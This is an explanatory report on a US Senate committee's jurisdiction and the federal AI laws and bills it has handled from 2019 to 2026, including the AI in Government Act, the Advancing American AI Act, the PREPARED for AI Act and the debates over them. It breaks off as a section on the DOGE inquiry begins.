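# The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and the Federal Government's Use of AI

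## The committee's powers and the AI laws it has produced

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (HSGAC) is the standing committee of the US Senate that handles legislation on how federal agencies are organized, staffed and managed. It also oversees most of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Senate bills on how the government buys or uses artificial intelligence (AI) usually go to this committee. Four such bills became law between 2020 and 2022: the AI in Government Act, the AI Training Act, the Advancing American AI Act and the FedRAMP Authorization Act. None of them regulates what AI companies sell to the public.

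### What the committee oversees

The committee's jurisdiction comes from a standing rule of the Senate, a resolution of the 108th Congress (2003–2004) and the resolution that funds its investigations. All three appear in the committee's *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress*. The standing rule covers the federal civil service, the organization of the executive branch, government information, the census, the Postal Service and several smaller subjects. It also gives the committee a duty to study the "efficiency, economy, and effectiveness" of every agency. The rule does not name AI or procurement (agencies' buying of goods and services). Bills on both subjects reach the committee as questions of agency management.

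The resolution of the 108th Congress added DHS to the committee's jurisdiction and gave the committee its present name. But it left large parts of the department to other committees, including jurisdiction over the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the Transportation Security Administration, customs revenue, and the immigration work of the border and immigration agencies. A bill on face scanners at airport checkpoints would therefore probably go to another committee, although this one could still hold a hearing on whether the scanners are worth the money.

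The Senate Commerce Committee handles bills on AI standards and the AI industry, as commercial AI in general is outside the Homeland Security Committee's jurisdiction. One example is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would formally establish an AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory. The Commerce Committee described the bill in *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*.

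The committee also joins the Budget Committee in vetting nominees for director and deputy director for budget at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out management laws. This power matters for AI because Congress has given OMB most of the work under the laws described below.

### Its tools and its chairs

The committee routinely uses hearings and markups. At a markup, it amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. The *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025) require a majority of members to be present for that final vote and a majority of those present to vote yes. Absent senators may record their positions by proxy, but proxies do not count in the tally. A bill that passes this vote is called a reported bill, but it is not yet law and may never get a vote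 on the Senate floor.

The committee can get facts about what agencies are doing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Committees can ask GAO to investigate a particular program. This committee also has a standing duty to examine GAO's reports and send the Senate any recommendations it thinks are warranted.

The committee's strongest tool is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Under the current rules, the chair can issue one alone after giving written notice to the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, and waiting 72 hours, not counting weekends. The chair can skip the wait if the ranking member waives it or if the chair certifies in writing that the subpoena must go out immediately. According to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a November 2026 client briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, most Senate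 committees require the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote for a subpoena. The briefing names two exceptions, this committee and its investigative arm, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Each committee can rewrite its rules when a new Congress opens in January.

The committee's power to investigate is broader than its power to write laws. Its funding resolution allows inquiries into "the records and activities of any persons, corporation, or other entity". A chair could therefore demand documents from an AI company even if a bill regulating that company would be hard to advance.

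Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, was chair in 2019 and 2020. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, held the post from 2021 through 2024, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has held it since January 2025. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, is due to succeed Paul in January 2027. Peters has been either chair or ranking member throughout. The ranking member in 2021 and 2022 was Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican who co-founded the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus and sponsored or cosponsored most of the committee's early AI bills.

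### The AI in Government Act of 2020

Committee bills often become law as a small part of a much larger bill, as the committee's first AI law did. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the AI in Government Act as S. 1363 in May 2019, with Portman, Cory Gardner and Kamala Harris as co-sponsors. At a markup that November, Portman and Peters offered a substitute that replaced the bill's entire text. The committee adopted the substitute and approved the bill by voice vote.

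The committee gave its reasons, mostly about productivity, the following June in Senate Report 116-225, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020). It cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that automating routine tasks could free up to 1.2 billion hours of federal employees' time and save up to $41.1 billion a year. It also noted worries about bias, decisions nobody could explain, and a shortage of people in government who understood the technology. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost around $2 million a year.

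Meanwhile, Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, had introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 2575. The House passed it on September 14, 2020 under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. In that debate, printed in the *Congressional Record* under *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, argued that legislation was needed. He praised President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI for promoting research and training, but said it had not set up the accountability or the governing policies that agencies using AI would need.

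Congress then included the text in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, the year-end spending law, which took effect on December 27, 2020. The enacted wording, which AGORA's public database of AI laws reproduces as *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), follows the House bill almost word for word. The Senate committee therefore lost some of what it had asked for. The law set a five-year term for a new AI center at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs much of the government's shared purchasing, instead of the ten years in the committee's version.

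Congress ordered OMB to send every agency a memorandum on AI within 270 days, which meant by late September 2021. OMB first had to publish a draft for public comment. The memorandum had to do four things:

- guide agencies' policies on buying and using AI, and identify which officials are responsible for it;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to using AI while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security;
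- set out best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, including ways to identify the data behind an algorithm;
- provide a template for agencies' own plans.

Within 180 days of the memorandum, each agency had to post a plan for following it or a written statement that it neither used AI nor expected to. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for a decade.

GSA's job was to run the AI Center of Excellence, which would bring experts together, publish information on agencies' AI projects and advise agencies on what to buy. GSA had opened the center in October 2019 in response to the bill, more than a year before it became law. The act authorized the center in law until December 27, 2025. A third agency, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets job categories for the civil service, had 18 months to define the skills that AI jobs require, create or update a job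 series for them, and forecast how many such employees each agency would need.

The act sets no standard that an AI system must meet before an agency may use it. Congress chose the topics and deadlines but left the substance to OMB, whose memoranda a later administration can replace.

### Two bills on deepfakes

The committee had less success with legislation on deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, audio or images made with AI. Portman introduced the Deepfake Report Act in July 2019, with Peters among the co-sponsors. It would have required DHS to send Congress five annual reports covering how foreign actors used deepfakes and what methods existed to detect them, according to a summary of the official cost estimate in LegiStorm's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). The committee reported the bill in September, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on October 24, 2019. It then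 stalled in a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB2065*, though Congress wrote a similar reporting duty for DHS into a defense law at the start of 2021. The Deepfake Task Force Act would have had DHS work with the White House science office to set up a temporary National Deepfake Provenance Task Force, with members from inside and outside government, to address the threat from forged content, according to ProPublica's summary of the bill. The committee approved it in August 2021 and reported it in May 2022. LegiScan's *US SB2559* lists no action after the bill was placed on the Senate calendar that same day.

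### The AI Training Act

Peters and Portman had more success with the Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act, or AI Training Act, a bill to train the people who buy technology for the government. They introduced it on July 29, 2021, and the committee approved it six days later without amendment. To support the bill, the committee's report, *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2021), quoted a warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had set up, that agencies relying only on contractors for digital expertise would lose the ability to judge what they were buying. The committee thought existing informal groups of interested employees were no substitute for a structured program.

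"We need to know that the AI we buy actually works," Portman said in a statement that Nextgov carried in *Bill to train acquisition workforce on AI clears Senate* (2021), adding that it should also meet standards for ethics and safety. The bill passed the Senate in December 2021 and the House in September 2022, by 393 votes to 29 according to FastDemocracy's *AI Training Act* page. It became law on October 17, 2022, and is the only one of the committee's AI laws that passed as a standalone bill.

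The workforce it covers is wider than contracting officers. In the text as Congress enacted it, *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022), it takes in agency employees responsible for:

- program management;
- planning, research, development, engineering, testing and evaluation of systems;
- procurement and contracting;
- logistics;
- cost estimating.

Agency heads can add other staff. The law does not cover the Department of Defense or the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile.

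OMB had one year to provide the training and must offer it at least annually after that. The course must cover the science behind AI, the main features of AI systems, the benefits for government, risks such as discrimination and threats to privacy, ways to reduce those risks, and future trends, including those in homeland and national security. OMB must revise the material at least every two years, measure how many people take part and collect their feedback. The program ends in October 2032, ten years after enactment.

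This law requires OMB to provide a course. It does not set a number of hours or forbid untrained employees to sign contracts for AI systems. The Congressional Budget Office expected five full-time staff to run the program, at about $2 million a year.

### The Advancing American AI Act

The Advancing American AI Act, the most detailed of the committee's AI laws, took the oddest path to passage. Peters and Portman introduced it as S. 1353 in April 2021, and the committee approved it in May. The Senate did not pass a version of it until December 15, 2022, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws. The NDAA is the yearly defense law, to which Congress often attaches unrelated bills. The committee filed its formal report on S. 1353 four days after the Senate vote, and the NDAA became law on December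 23.

**Procurement.** In the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), as reproduced by AGORA, Congress gave OMB a year to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that contracts for AI systems follow OMB's guidance and protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The contracts must also settle who owns the data a contractor handles and how the contractor will secure it, and include considerations for protecting training data and algorithms against tampering and misuse. OMB must update its approach at least every two years and brief the committee on it. This part of the act expires in December 2027.

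DHS also had to issue its own policies on acquiring and using AI within 180 days, with its privacy and civil rights officers taking part. By the same deadline, its inspector general had to identify the training and investment the office's staff would need to keep up with AI.

OMB must require each agency to keep an AI use-case inventory, which lists how the agency uses or plans to use AI. Agencies share their inventories with one another and publish them as far as practicable, withholding sensitive law enforcement and national security information. As the trade publication MeriTalk noted, the act put into law a requirement that President Trump had imposed by executive order in December 2020. Ending the requirement early therefore takes an act of Congress, whereas a president could have revoked the order alone.

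But the duty lasts only five years. OMB had 60 days from enactment to impose it, so counting from that deadline, the duty expires in about February 2028.

The bill that Peters and Portman first introduced would have done more with these lists. Under the original text of S. 1353, which survives in the reported version of the *Advancing American AI Act* (2022), agencies would have made inventories every year for ten years. They would also have had to check each AI application already in use against OMB's guidance, then either plan fixes for the ones that fell short or retire them. The law does not require this check of individual applications. It did start the inventories sooner than the original bill and add civil rights and the security of training data to the contract rules. Dropping the check is still the bigger change, because an agency can comply with the inventory section by accurately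 listing a system that performs badly.

**Pilot projects.** OMB had to choose four new uses of AI and ensure that pilots began within a year. Each pilot had to use products already on the market to link data that agencies hold in separate systems. At least one had to concern supply chains and logistics, such as predicting demand for medical supplies or speeding disaster relief. At least one other had to address a problem from a list of management problems that includes fraud, improper payments and grant compliance. Agencies running the pilots had to assess the risks beforehand, including the chance that a system would not perform as designed or that its training data was poor. They also had to use privacy-preserving techniques where feasible, such as federated learning, which trains a model on several databases without pooling the records. Congress wanted working AI capabilities from all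 four pilots within three years. This section of the law also expires in December 2027.

Another section made it easier to buy innovative commercial products by raising a ceiling in an existing purchasing program from $10 million to $25 million and extending the program to 2027. Peters and Portman had included both changes in their first draft, so the bill contained more than safeguards from the start.

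**Exemptions.** The act exempts the intelligence agencies entirely and the Department of Defense from the inventory section only. An earlier NDAA had already imposed an inventory requirement on the department, and an analyst quoted by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, saw Congress as extending that requirement to the rest of government. The act's definition of an "artificial intelligence system" also excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, giving a word processor and a map navigation system as examples. That line was easier to draw in 2022, before office software came with a built-in general-purpose AI assistant. The exclusion affects the contract rules, which use the defined term. The inventory section refers instead to "use cases", which the act does not define, so OMB's instructions largely determine how much ordinary office AI belongs in the inventories.

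### The FedRAMP Authorization Act

The same NDAA included the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which has a large effect on the AI products agencies can use, although it sets no rules specifically for AI. The act put into law the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB had created by memorandum in 2011 and GSA runs. FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services, which vendors run on their own or rented computers and customers reach over a network.

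Agencies use most leading AI models as cloud services, so a vendor generally has to go through FedRAMP before its model can handle federal data. The vendor documents its security controls, an assessor tests them, and the results go into an authorization package. Before 2022, a vendor approved by one agency could face much the same review at the next. The act established a presumption of adequacy, which requires other agencies to presume that a FedRAMP-authorized service's security assessment is good enough for their own use unless they can show a need for something more. Each agency still makes the final decision on whether to use a service.

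This arrangement favors companies that already have approval. A large cloud provider can add an AI model to an environment that has passed review, while a small AI company must either pay for its own review before it has federal customers or sell through an approved provider. The review covers only security, and OMB's AI guidance covers accuracy and bias. A chatbot with a FedRAMP authorization can therefore still give wrong answers about veterans' benefits.

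Congress also set the FedRAMP act to expire after five years, in December 2027. The contract and pilot sections of the Advancing American AI Act expire the same month, and the inventory duty expires about two months later. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, so he will not be there to help renew these provisions.

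## The case for more rules in law: Peters's hearings and bills, 2023–2024

The laws of 2020 and 2022 required agencies to list their AI systems and OMB to train the people who buy them. They did not require agencies to test a system before using it on the public, or to tell people that software had helped decide their case. As chair in 2023 and 2024, Peters tried to add both requirements. The committee approved three of his bills, each with at least one Republican co-sponsor, but the full Senate voted on none of them. The dates of the bills' last recorded actions come from Congress Docket's pages on the *TAG Act* and the other two bills.

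| Bill | Main subject | Republican co-sponsors | Committee vote | Reported to the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Automated Governance Act (S. 1865) | Notice and appeals | Mike Braun, James Lankford | 10–1, June 2023 | August 22, 2023 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2293) | Who is responsible for AI in each agency | John Cornyn | 10–2, July 2023 | September 10, 2024 |
| PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495) | Buying, testing and monitoring AI | Thom Tillis | 8–3, July 2024 | December 16, 2024 |

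### Why Peters wanted legislation

Peters's case began with harm that software had already done to people dealing with government. The committee's report on the first bill, the *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023), described a facial recognition app that US Customs and Border Protection required migrants to use to apply for asylum at the Mexican border. The app failed to register many people with darker skin. The report also described algorithms that at least a dozen states used to decide who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. These algorithms wrongly cut off help to thousands of people with disabilities. When applicants in at least one state asked how the formula worked, they were told it was a trade secret.

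Senator Gary Peters's office also cited a study of the Internal Revenue Service in its press release *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Transparency*. The study found that an automated system was more likely to recommend Black taxpayers than white taxpayers for audits. In its later report, *PREPARED for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the committee said that an immigration court had wrongly denied asylum to a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee because of a badly trained translation tool.

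Some of the committee's examples fit Peters's bills better than others. The bills covered only federal agencies, so they would not have applied to the Medicaid algorithms, which states ran. The border app, the tax audits and the immigration court are closer to what Congress could have fixed with these bills.

Peters held a series of hearings on AI, starting in March 2023. The witness list for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group; Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University; and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Venkatasubramanian told the senators that AI "needs guardrails" just as drugs, cars and planes do, according to WFTV (2023), a Florida television station. Peters said that people often distrust AI systems because they cannot see how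 they work, according to the committee's *Peters Convenes Hearing to Examine Potential Risks and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence*. On this view, safeguards would help agencies adopt AI. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, though, because a federal regulator has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it, while Peters's bills would have left each agency to check its own systems.

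A second hearing, in May 2023, covered AI in government, and a third, that September, covered procurement. The fourth, in November 2023, was on the philosophy of AI, and the fifth, in January 2024, was on AI for government services.

The second argument, made at the procurement hearing, is about buying power. According to the transcript, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), Peters said that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors and that the industry had no standard way to evaluate AI for risk. He argued that if the government wrote such standards into its contracts, it could shape how companies build AI for everyone else. IBM made the same argument when it endorsed PREPARED, saying that federal purchasing power "can set the bar for adopting trustworthy AI," in a statement that the committee printed in *Committee Passes Peters and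 Tillis Bipartisan Bill*.

IBM sells technology to the government and can afford the paperwork, so its support is weak evidence that smaller companies could cope. Federal standards also might not spread, because a vendor could build a well-documented version of its product for agencies and keep selling the old one to everyone else.

At the hearing, Rayid Ghani, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a narrower and perhaps better reason to regulate purchases. He said that building an AI system takes hundreds or even thousands of design choices, which determine how the system behaves. An agency that buys a system without stating its goals leaves those choices to the developer. Ghani said agencies often shopped for AI before defining the problem or asking whether AI was the right tool for it. He wanted them to buy for specific uses and to start from common contract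 templates, which he said did not exist. Both ideas later appeared in PREPARED.

Paul, then the ranking member, argued in his opening statement that the danger came from officials using AI. He pointed to a Pentagon program that sought to use AI to help social media platforms moderate content on a larger scale. He also cited a federal appeals court's finding that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing platforms to remove posts. His fear could support a law limiting agencies' use of AI, but PREPARED's list of banned uses did not include monitoring what people say online.

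The third argument is that a law outlasts the administration in office, while an OMB memorandum may not. MeriTalk described the House version of the AI LEAD Act as an attempt to put the post of Chief AI Officer into law and make a council of those officers permanent. The Congressional Budget Office expected existing orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the requirements of the Transparent Automated Governance Act, and put the bill's extra cost at less than $500,000. Much of what Congress would have gained from the bill was therefore protection against a later change of policy at the White House.

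### Notice and appeal

The Transparent Automated Governance Act was the simplest of the three. It gave OMB 270 days to tell agencies how to do three things:

- notify people when they are interacting with certain automated systems;
- notify people when such a system has helped make a "critical decision" about them;
- let people appeal an unfavorable critical decision and have a human review it.

OMB would have had to publish draft guidance and take public comments for 180 days. Agencies would then have had another 270 days to carry out the guidance. GAO would have checked whether they complied, and the act would have expired after ten years.

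The reach of these rights depended on the bill's definitions. The U.S. Senate's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023) defined a critical decision as one that affects a particular person's or group's access to something important, such as education or a job, or the terms of that access. The version Peters introduced also listed public benefits, credit, asylum, healthcare and housing. An automated system was any process based on statistics or on data about individuals that substantially influenced the decision. It did not have to use AI in the modern sense, and could even be done on paper. This breadth made sense given the Medicaid cases, since a crude formula can wrongly deny benefits as easily as a neural network can.

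But OMB could also have listed systems that the act would not cover. An administration that disliked the law could have used that list to narrow the law's scope, although it would have had to publish a draft first.

The act would not have required an agency's system to be accurate. It relied on people to notice mistakes and complain, which works best when they have the time and knowledge to appeal. An applicant who was told that a formula was a trade secret would at least have had a right to a plain-language description and a human review.

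Paul cast the only vote against the bill. Lankford, Mitt Romney, Rick Scott and Josh Hawley, all Republicans, voted for it, and the two absent Republicans recorded their support by proxy. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House that December with co-sponsors from both parties, according to Government Executive's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose public-impacting AI uses* (2024).

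### One official responsible for AI

The AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment Act, or AI LEAD Act, responded to the complaint that most agencies had nobody clearly in charge of AI. The reported text, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2024), would have given every agency head 45 days to name a Chief AI Officer. At the 24 largest agencies, the officer would have needed a rank above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Agencies would have had to choose a full-time employee where practicable, and explain to GAO why not if they chose someone else.

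The officer would encourage the use of AI, but would also write a risk plan that named uses the agency should avoid, and review systems already in operation for possible harm. The officers of the largest agencies would sit on a council chaired by the OMB director. Each of those agencies would also set up a coordination board, and every agency would write an AI strategy. GAO would report within two years on whether the new officers were effective, what AI was costing and which jobs it might displace.

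Paul said the proposal "seems like a good idea on the surface" but objected to giving agencies new money for such posts, MeriTalk reported. The committee rejected his amendment to end the act after two years.

The committee changed when the bill would expire, which weakened the argument that a law lasts longer than a memorandum. Peters's first version would have expired after ten years. The reported version required OMB to issue a new directive on AI leadership within five years, and the whole act would have lapsed 90 days after that directive. Because five years was only a deadline, an OMB director who wanted to end the law could have issued the directive in the first year.

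The bill then waited more than a year for its formal report. By then, an OMB memorandum had told agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers, so the bill would mostly have made an existing post harder to abolish. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 8756, in June 2024. The idea returned in a bill text from April 2026, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), which has a subtitle called "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment". The text appears to belong to the American Leadership in AI Act, a package covered by MeriTalk that contains more than 20 proposals from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

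Peters also wanted managers to understand what they were approving. At the September 2023 hearing, he mentioned a bill to extend AI training from procurement staff to all federal managers and supervisors. This was apparently the AI Leadership Training Act, which the committee reported in November 2023, according to GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leadership Training Act*.

### The PREPARED for AI Act

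PREPARED was the most ambitious of the three bills. Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, argued that agencies needed a robust framework for buying and using AI as the technology spread. The bill would have put much of that framework into law, including a Chief AI Officer in each agency and a council like the one in the AI LEAD Act.

The committee narrowed the bill before approving it. As Peters and Tillis introduced it in June 2024, the U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) would have required each agency to sort its uses of AI into at least four classes: unacceptable, high, medium and low risk. It also covered independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The replacement text, Peters's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, left out the regulators and kept only the high-risk class. It also softened some terms for high-risk AI contracts, replacing the agency's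 right to suspend a dangerous system with a provision that the agency "may consider" doing so.

A use of AI counted as high risk if its output was a principal basis for a decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights, or on their access to things such as housing, jobs, credit, healthcare or social services. It also counted if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could substantially affect safety, including the safety of critical infrastructure.

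#### An example: screening benefit claims

Starting 120 days after the bill's enactment, an agency would have needed a Chief AI Officer before it could buy any AI, such as a tool that reads disability claims and recommends which ones to refuse. Each of the 24 largest agencies would also have needed a governance board led by its deputy head.

The Chief AI Officer would then have had to classify the tool. If staff based their refusals mainly on its recommendations, the use would have been high risk. If the tool only sorted claims into queues, the agency could have argued that the use was not high risk. The bill allowed a low-risk use inside a high-risk program, which would have spared harmless office software from heavy paperwork but also given agencies a reason to describe their tools as mere aids. As a check, agencies would have published each use's risk level with a short explanation, and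 GAO would have reported annually for several years on whether they were classifying uses correctly.

For a high-risk tool, the officer would next have considered whether the agency needed a targeted impact assessment, meaning a structured study of the tool's likely effects on privacy, civil rights, accessibility or another area. The contract with the vendor would have had to include:

- disclosure of what the tool was meant to do and its potential risks;
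- notice to the agency of any "adverse outcome", with an explanation of the cause;
- protection of the government's rights in its data, including against unauthorized use to train commercial products;
- separation of non-public government data from other data;
- continuing tests of the tool in its actual use.

Adverse outcomes would have included a claim wrongly refused because the tool's output was made up, biased or inconsistent. The vendor would also have supplied documents on the types of data used to train the tool, how it had evaluated the tool, and the tool's known limits. The Chief AI Officer would have decided whether the documents were good enough.

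Before deploying the tool, the agency had to test it in a real-world setting with safeguards. It also had to set rules for human involvement and plain-language notice, and train staff on when to override the tool. It had to consult affected people only "if appropriate".

Finally, the agency would have had to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If the test showed that the tool wrongly recommended refusing 2 of every 100 valid claims, and the agency received 50,000 valid claims a year, 1,000 people would face a wrongful refusal unless staff caught the mistake. The bill set no maximum error rate. If the risks outweighed the benefits and the agency could not reduce them, the bill said the agency "may decide to reevaluate" the use, but did not flatly forbid it to go ahead. Congress and OMB could, however, have asked for the agency's reasoning.

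Once the tool was running, the agency had to monitor it, have a way to shut it down, and review its safeguards at least yearly. An agency head could waive the pre-deployment steps for up to a year, for instance if they would have unacceptably impeded critical work. The waiver had to go to OMB and the two congressional oversight committees within 15 days of being granted. If the agency still could not comply when the waiver expired, it had to stop using the tool.

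Under PREPARED, a person whose claim the agency refused would have received notice that AI had played a part, but the bill set up no appeals process. The Transparent Automated Governance Act included a right to appeal, so the two bills would have worked better together than alone.

The timetable for older systems looks like a drafting problem. The pre-deployment rules for high-risk uses would have taken effect 18 months after enactment, but another clause applied the same section to AI already in use after 270 days. An agency with an old screening tool might have had to meet the rules well before an agency buying a new one.

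#### Banned uses and pilot programs

PREPARED would have banned three uses. Agencies could not have used AI to read emotions from people's faces and potentially act on the result. They could not have used biometric data, such as face images or voice recordings, to infer traits like race, religion or political opinion and take action against someone on that basis. An exception would have let investigators of child sexual abuse estimate a person's age. Agencies also could not have scored people's trustworthiness or social standing from their behavior in ways that might lead to discrimination. The waiver would not have applied to these bans.

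The bill also tried to make it easier for agencies to buy technology. One optional program would have let them buy commercial products in three phases: up to a year to prove that an idea was workable, a small-scale trial, and then paying for full use. Each contract could have been worth up to $25 million. A second optional program, for research and prototypes, would have capped each contract at $10 million. Both programs would have ended five years after the government updated its purchasing rules.

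The Congressional Budget Office expected PREPARED to cost $86 million from 2025 to 2029, of which $77 million was for these two optional programs and $9 million was for policy development and reporting. The estimate has no separate line for testing individual high-risk systems, so the $9 million may understate what the safeguards would have cost agencies.

Peters's AI bills lost their Republican support on the committee in about a year. In June 2023 every Republican on the committee except Paul had backed his bill on notice and appeals, counting proxies. In July 2024 all seven Republicans opposed PREPARED, including Lankford, who had co-sponsored the earlier bill. They did so even though the committee had already limited most duties to high-risk uses and added a study of the bill's effect on small businesses. Tillis was not on the committee, so the bill advanced on the votes of Democrats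 and Kyrsten Sinema, an independent.

The House Oversight Committee had its own government-wide bill, the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532), so the two chambers would also have had to agree on one approach. Peters filed the report on PREPARED on December 16, 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended, and the bill went no further than the Senate calendar.

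## The case for fewer rules, and the committee since 2025

Seven Republicans opposed the PREPARED for AI Act in July 2024: Rand Paul, Ron Johnson, James Lankford, Mitt Romney, Rick Scott, Josh Hawley and Roger Marshall. They held different views of AI law. Scott later sponsored a ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies, and Hawley now wants AI companies to pay for damage their products cause. Paul, who became chair in January 2025, had objected to Peters's approach because he did not want to pay for new AI posts and thought the greater danger was officials using AI to police speech.

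### Objections to the Peters bills

Paul objected to the AI LEAD Act on grounds of cost, but the official cost estimates for Peters's other two bills give that argument little support. Without its optional buying programs, PREPARED would have cost the whole government less than $2 million a year, and the notice-and-appeals bill even less.

Delay probably costs more than salaries do. Suppose an agency wants software that catches fraudulent benefit claims. PREPARED might have required the agency to assess the tool, negotiate special contract terms and run a trial, and the agency would have kept paying the fraudulent claims in the meantime. Peters and Tillis had partly answered this objection by limiting most of the bill's duties to high-risk uses and allowing temporary waivers.

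Paul's failed amendment would have ended the AI LEAD Act after two years. An early end date forces Congress to decide whether a new office is worth keeping. But GAO also had up to two years to report on whether the new officers were effective, so the act could have expired just as the report came out.

Opponents of detailed legislation can also argue that fixed rules become outdated quickly. For example, OMB told agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers while the AI LEAD Act was still waiting for its formal report. Peters's bills had some protection against this, because they had expiry dates and their main tests depended on what a system did to people, whatever technology it used. Even so, PREPARED's test for high-risk AI depended on whether a system's output was a principal basis for a decision. That test suits a program that scores benefit claims but applies poorly to an AI agent, a system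 that carries out tasks by itself, which could delete an agency's records without anyone making a decision based on its output.

The sponsors wanted a law mainly so that a new administration could not withdraw the safeguards by memorandum. OMB replaced the Biden administration's AI memoranda within months of President Trump's return in 2025, which shows how easily that can happen. OMB also acted far faster than Congress has on any of Peters's three bills, so a new law may seem unnecessary if OMB can already issue the same instructions.

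Paul's argument about speech is harder to answer, because it concerns what the government might do with AI that works well. An accurate system for finding disfavored opinions is more dangerous than an inaccurate one, and testing would not fix that. The AI LEAD Act would even have given each agency an official whose job included encouraging the use of AI. Peters's bills came closest to addressing the problem with PREPARED's ban on using biometric data to infer people's political opinions and then act against them, but that ban would not have stopped an agency from using AI to read their posts. A short law against that practice would have addressed Paul's concern more directly than anything in the three bills.

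### The committee's agenda under Paul

As chair, Paul decided which bills the committee took up. The committee's release *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Advances Legislation and Nominations* lists bills it approved under his leadership, on subjects such as improper payments to dead people, secret spending, over-budget projects and lobbying. None has AI in its title. Most passed with no votes against, so Paul and Peters could still work together on management bills.

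The batch included Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board to review federal funding for dangerous biological research. The bill passed 11–2, so new oversight bodies were possible under his chairmanship.

The committee's agendas for 2026 are similar. It took up two resolutions on District of Columbia taxes in February, a nominee for secretary of homeland security in March and budget recommendations in May. The committee's *Business Meeting* (2026) agenda for August 5 was much longer, with 17 bills, a contempt of Congress resolution and 42 measures to name post offices. Several of the bills concerned wasteful spending or federal regulation, including one to reward employees who find savings and another on rules issued in the last days of an administration. Again, no title mentioned AI, and the list had no successor to PREPARED or the AI LEAD Act, though a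 bill on contracting or hiring can affect how agencies use AI without naming it.

The committee held another business meeting on December 1, 2026. Any bill it has approved must pass both chambers before the new Congress opens on January 3, 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

In June 2025 Scott and Peters introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using AI made by foreign adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The leaders of the House committee on competition with China, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar and Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a companion bill.

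The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that looks for security risks in the technology the government buys, would draw up a list of AI products from those countries. OMB would publish the list, and the council would have to update it at least every 180 days. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list except for research and testing, for counterterrorism and similar security work, or where a ban would endanger an essential function. An agency using one of these exemptions would have to notify OMB and Congress in writing. A company could get its product off the list by showing that no foreign adversary had made it.

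This rule is much simpler than those in PREPARED because it depends on where a product comes from, not on how well it works. An official can check a list in minutes, whereas testing a benefits tool can take months. But the list would not protect anyone from a badly designed American system. It could also be hard to apply to Chinese models that anyone can download. If an American company modifies one and runs it on its own servers in Virginia, the council would have to decide whether the result still counts as Chinese.

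The bill was not in the batch described above or on the August 5 agenda, although a Republican committee member and the ranking member supported it. Congress enacted a narrower ban in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It requires the Department of Defense to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems. The ban does not cover civilian agencies such as the Social Security Administration, so a ban there depends on the Scott–Peters bill or the agencies' own policies.

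### Peters's inquiry into DOGE

Peters spent much of 2025 investigating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team President Trump set up that January. As ranking member he could not issue subpoenas, so his staff relied on letters, visits to agencies and whistleblowers. In September they published a report on DOGE's work at the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management.

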